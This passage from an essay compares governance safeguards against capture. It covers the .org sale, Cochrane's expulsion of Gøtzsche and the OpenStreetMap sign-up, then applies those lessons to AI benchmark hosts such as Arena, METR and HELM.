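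Ethos tried to reassure .org's users by making commitments ICANN could enforce. It offered to limit price rises until June 2027 and to create a Stewardship Council that could veto changes to PIR's policies on censorship and users' data. But PIR's board would have approved the council's members. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) warned that the owners could therefore capture the council meant to restrain them. Ethos also said it planned to invest for ten years, but made no enforceable commitment to do so.

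California's attorney general supervises ICANN because it is a Californian charity. On 15 April 2020 he wrote to ICANN, urging it to reject the sale and saying he would take "whatever action necessary" to protect nonprofits. ICANN refused consent on 30 April. It said the letter alone had not decided the matter, but the letter must have made approval look riskier. Pennsylvania's attorney general and a court there had yet to rule on PIR's conversion, so they might have stopped the sale if ICANN had not.

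Ethos said the refusal set "a dangerous precedent" (Murphy, 2020, *"Dangerous precedent" as ICANN rejects $1.13 billion .org buyout*). Investors have reason to dislike a contract that lets an outsider block a sale on broad public-interest grounds. But the contract protected .org's users more than PIR's nonprofit status, which had not stopped the Internet Society from agreeing to sell.

### Cochrane's expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche

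Cochrane, a charity that reviews medical evidence, had a fight over who controlled it, even though nobody was trying to buy it. Its founder, Iain Chalmers, had wanted members to resist its becoming "dominated by any nation, institution, or individual", according to *Has Cochrane lost its way?* (Newman, 2019). By 2018, its central office was tightening its authority over research centres that had once run themselves.

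Peter Gøtzsche helped found Cochrane, directed its Nordic centre and was a fierce critic of drug companies. In 2017 members elected him to the board with the most votes of 11 candidates. On 13 September 2018 the board voted six to five, with one abstention, to expel him. Gartlehner, Hammerstein and colleagues (2018), four board members who resigned in protest, called the decision "disproportionate" and said that expelling "inconvenient members" went against Cochrane's ethos.

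Their resignations forced two appointed members to leave as well, because Cochrane's rules fixed the balance between elected and appointed seats (Verbeek 2018, *Statement of Cochrane Work Review Group Editorial Base on recent developments*). Half of the 12 voters had therefore gone by 25 September, when the board considered Gøtzsche's response and unanimously confirmed his expulsion. Hawkes (2018) pointed out in *Cochrane board confirms dismissal of director at appeal* that his appeal was likely to fail once his supporters had left.

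The board said it expelled him for his behaviour. Cochrane (2018) accused him of years of disruptive conduct and of presenting his own views as Cochrane's, including as an expert witness in a criminal trial. Cochrane (2018) later told members that he once had to apologise for suggesting that its editors might be protecting the drug industry. Eleven of the 12 voters found that he had broken the trustees' code of conduct, so at least four of the five who opposed his expulsion must have agreed with that finding. This is good evidence that the complaints were more than a pretext, though it doesn't show that expulsion was the right penalty.

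Gøtzsche blamed pressure from people who disliked his criticism of drug companies. In Nordic Cochrane Centre's *A moral governance crisis* (2018), he complained that Cochrane's executives were increasingly unwilling to say anything that might bother the industry. He also said they had stalled his proposal to bar authors with financial ties to a company from reviewing its products. Two months before the vote, he had co-written an article attacking Cochrane's review of the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical cancer. The board replied that complaints about the article came late and had not prompted its investigation, according to KQED's *Turmoil Erupts Over Expulsion of Vaccine Critic from Leading Medical Group*.

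Undark's *‘Evidence-Based Medicine’ and the Expulsion of Peter Gøtzsche* (2019) reported that an independent legal team had not concluded that Cochrane's policy warranted any sanction. The trustees could decide for themselves, but they had less support for the harshest penalty available. In 2025 Cochrane took down its 2018 statements about Gøtzsche. He treats this as a confession in *Cochrane Admitted Guilt for Defamation*, but according to the letter he quotes, Cochrane acted "without any admission" and still considered his removal appropriate.

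Cochrane had an income of about $13 million in 2018, mostly from royalties on its library of reviews. Several governments each contributed more than $1 million a year, and the Gates Foundation gave $1.15 million in 2016. Drug companies did not fund Cochrane. The board told members that it had no financial relationship with industry, and its policy banned commercial sponsorship of individual reviews.

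The industry's easier route into Cochrane was through the people who wrote the reviews. *Moral entrepreneurship, the power‐knowledge nexus, and the Cochrane “crisis”* (Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and colleagues, 2019) describes a grey zone in the policy, which required researchers who had run company-sponsored trials to declare them but still let them write reviews. It also notes that some of Cochrane's philanthropic donors had links to industry. None of this shows that a company arranged Gøtzsche's expulsion. Greenhalgh and colleagues thought each side's account had some validity, which fits the evidence better than Gøtzsche's claim of a plot or the board's claim that the dispute was only about conduct.

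Cochrane later moved part of the way towards Gøtzsche's proposal, which would have allowed no authors with relevant financial conflicts of interest. Cochrane's old rule required a simple majority of a review's authors to be free of conflicts, according to *Cochrane announces a new, more rigorous “conflict of interest” policy* (Soares-Weiser, 2019). Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2020) raised this to two-thirds and required the first and last authors, usually the most influential, to have no relevant financial conflicts. In a team of nine, this reduced the number of authors who could have such conflicts from four to three.

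### The mass sign-up at OpenStreetMap

At Cochrane, a majority removed someone the members had elected. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, which supports a free world map edited by volunteers, risked a company adding enough new members to change the result of an election.

On 15 November 2018, a month before a board election, 100 people joined the foundation, which already had about 1,040 members. Investigators traced most of their email addresses to GlobalLogic, a company that provides mapping services. At the usual fee of £15, 100 memberships cost only £1,500. The newcomers would have made up less than 9% of the membership, but if 40% of the existing members had voted, they could have cast 19% of the votes.

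The OpenStreetMap Foundation's board had seven days to reject new members without giving a reason. It heard about the sign-ups on the fifth day and voted down a proposal to reject them provisionally. The newcomers still couldn't vote, because the foundation's articles required voters to have been members for the 30 days before the annual meeting. The foundation took this to mean they had to join before 15 November, so they were at most a day late. Its *100 new OSMF membership accounts on 2018.11.15* says other legal interpretations were possible.

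GlobalLogic denied that the accounts were fake. The OSMF Membership Working Group investigated and concluded that the company was "not being truthful" and had organised the sign-ups. The investigators strongly suspected an attempt to influence the election but did not know the motive. One of them, Guillaume Rischard, had also been a candidate, so an outside investigator would have been more convincing. In February 2019 the board accepted GlobalLogic's offer to withdraw the memberships.

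Spreng and Rischard (2019) afterwards proposed allowing more time to reject applicants, reporting regularly on new members and recruiting more people. Recruitment would help most if the new members voted. With 10,000 active members, a bloc of 100 would have about 1% of the vote.

### Asset locks and voting rules

An asset lock is a legal rule that restricts the sale of an organisation's assets or their use for private profit. Many locks permit a sale at a fair price but control what happens to the money. A British community interest company, for example, can normally transfer assets below market value only to another body with an asset lock or for the benefit of the community. American charities that close must direct their remaining assets to charitable or public purposes.

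Locks of this kind would not have blocked the sale of .org. Ethos was offering a large sum, which the Internet Society would have kept as a charitable endowment. The lock would have protected the registry's value, but the registry itself could still have changed owners. To protect the registry, a rule has to name it and require consent from someone who gains nothing from the sale, as ICANN's contract did.

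A host run by its members can limit how many votes or board seats one company's employees hold. If OpenStreetMap had capped each company at 5% of all possible votes, GlobalLogic's 100 new members could have had only 54 votes alongside the existing 1,040. Members would have to disclose their employers, and a company could still evade the cap by recruiting friends or contractors. A longer waiting period is easier to enforce because the host only needs to know when each person joined.

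Staggered boards slow a takeover by putting only some seats up for election each year. If a board has nine seats and members elect three a year, a group that wins every seat contested needs two elections to gain a majority. The delay gives other members time to organise. It also protects a board that has already been captured, because members need just as long to vote out its majority.

The four cases called for different protections:

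| Case | Who could decide | What permitted or stopped it | Protection that mattered or could have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with Code | Meta | Meta's ownership permitted closure | A duty to offer the site and its name to a successor |
| .org | The Internet Society, with ICANN's consent | ICANN refused consent | The consent clause |
| Cochrane | A majority of voting trustees | Six votes to five permitted expulsion | A two-thirds vote and an outside appeal panel |
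| OpenStreetMap | Members who had joined in time | The 30-day rule stopped the newcomers from voting | A longer waiting period and a cap on company votes |

A two-thirds rule would have required eight of Cochrane's 12 voters to support expulsion. But it also protects a board member whose behaviour is intolerable. An outside appeal panel would deal with that problem better, because it could uphold a justified expulsion without asking the board to judge its own decision.

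### How much the right to copy protects users

An open licence lets users who dislike a project's new owner copy its work and continue elsewhere, without having to win a vote. Programmers call this a fork. OpenStreetMap's map data has such a licence, so a company that took over its foundation could not have stopped volunteers from starting again with the same map. GISAID's users don't have this option because its terms forbid them to pass on its virus data.

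The right to copy works best for a record of past results, such as Papers with Code. It would not have helped .org's users, because the internet's address system allows only one operator of .org. Gøtzsche's supporters could have founded another review group, but they couldn't simply have copied Cochrane's library. Only about half of its reviews were free to read, and free access doesn't always include permission to republish.

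A leaderboard is somewhere in between. Suppose volunteers copied Arena's software and wanted to rank 100 current models with 1,000 new votes for each. Every comparison involves two models, so they would need 50,000 comparisons. At 500 a day, this would take 100 days, and newer models would appear before the volunteers finished.

Old votes would be of limited use to a copy of Arena. They can show how Arena calculated an earlier ranking, but they contain no information about models released later. If the copy attracted half of Arena's visitors, each site would collect half as many votes as Arena does now, and the random error in both rankings would be about 41% higher.

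A benchmark with secret questions is even harder to copy. Outsiders may have its software and public examples, but they can't run the same test without the secret questions. If the old host gives them the questions, they also need a way to show that no developer obtained a copy during the move. Writing new questions would avoid this problem, but the new scores wouldn't be comparable with earlier ones.

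Reputation doesn't transfer with the files either. Buyers may keep quoting the old leaderboard because they know its name, even after its best staff have left. The right to copy protects evidence well and gives users some bargaining power, but it can't guarantee that they will still have a trustworthy ranking. A host could make that more likely by agreeing in advance to pass its name, web address and secret questions to an independent successor.

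### The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure

The Principles of Open Scholarly Infrastructure (POSI) combine several of these protections. Geoffrey Bilder, Jennifer Lin and Cameron Neylon published them in 2015 for services that researchers share. Adopters include Crossref, which registers permanent identifiers for scholarly papers.

Under the principles, the people who rely on a service should govern it, and it should operate openly. The organisation running it should build a reserve that could pay for about a year's operations, use temporary grants only for temporary work, and earn money from services instead of selling data. Its software and data should be open, within the limits of privacy law, so that others can take over if it fails.

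Under POSI, an organisation should also have a "living will", a public plan for closing and handing its assets to a successor that will follow the same principles. Such a plan could have prevented the gap of almost a year between the closure of Papers with Code and its revival. A scoring host's plan would also need to cover secret questions, because publishing them while they are still in use would ruin the test. The host could give a sealed copy to a university or another independent body and release the questions once it had replaced them.

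POSI's weakness is that organisations adopt it voluntarily and assess themselves, so a new board could easily abandon it. A host that wants to bind future boards has to put the main commitments in its articles or contracts and give an outsider the right to enforce them.

### Protections at current AI hosts

METR and Epoch AI are American nonprofits, so charity law restricts what can happen to their assets. But METR's most valuable assets are its staff and its access to developers, and those restrictions can't preserve either. Epoch can't promise OpenAI's FrontierMath problems to a successor without OpenAI's permission.

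Another group could use the ARC Prize Foundation's public code and puzzles to continue part of the foundation's work, but would need its private questions and agreements with developers to continue the rest. Two of the three board members the foundation names work at the same AI company, so a limit on seats per employer would affect its board.

MLCommons gives each member organisation one vote, so a large company cannot gain votes by enrolling its employees, as GlobalLogic might have done at OpenStreetMap. The open code and stored answers of Stanford's HELM give others a strong right to copy it. But Stanford published its maintenance policy only when it wound the project down. With a living will, users would have known years earlier what to expect.

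Arena's users have the weakest protection of these groups. Its testing policy sets rules for models, but the company can rewrite that policy, so it wouldn't bind a buyer. Outsiders can't copy Arena's full record because the company no longer promises to release all its votes. The project began at Berkeley, but the University of California would have a conflict of interest as its guardian because the university's investment arm owns shares in Arena and could profit from a sale, much as the Internet Society would have done. Arena could instead deposit its full voting record with a body that has no stake in the company, under a contract requiring publication if a developer gained control of Arena.
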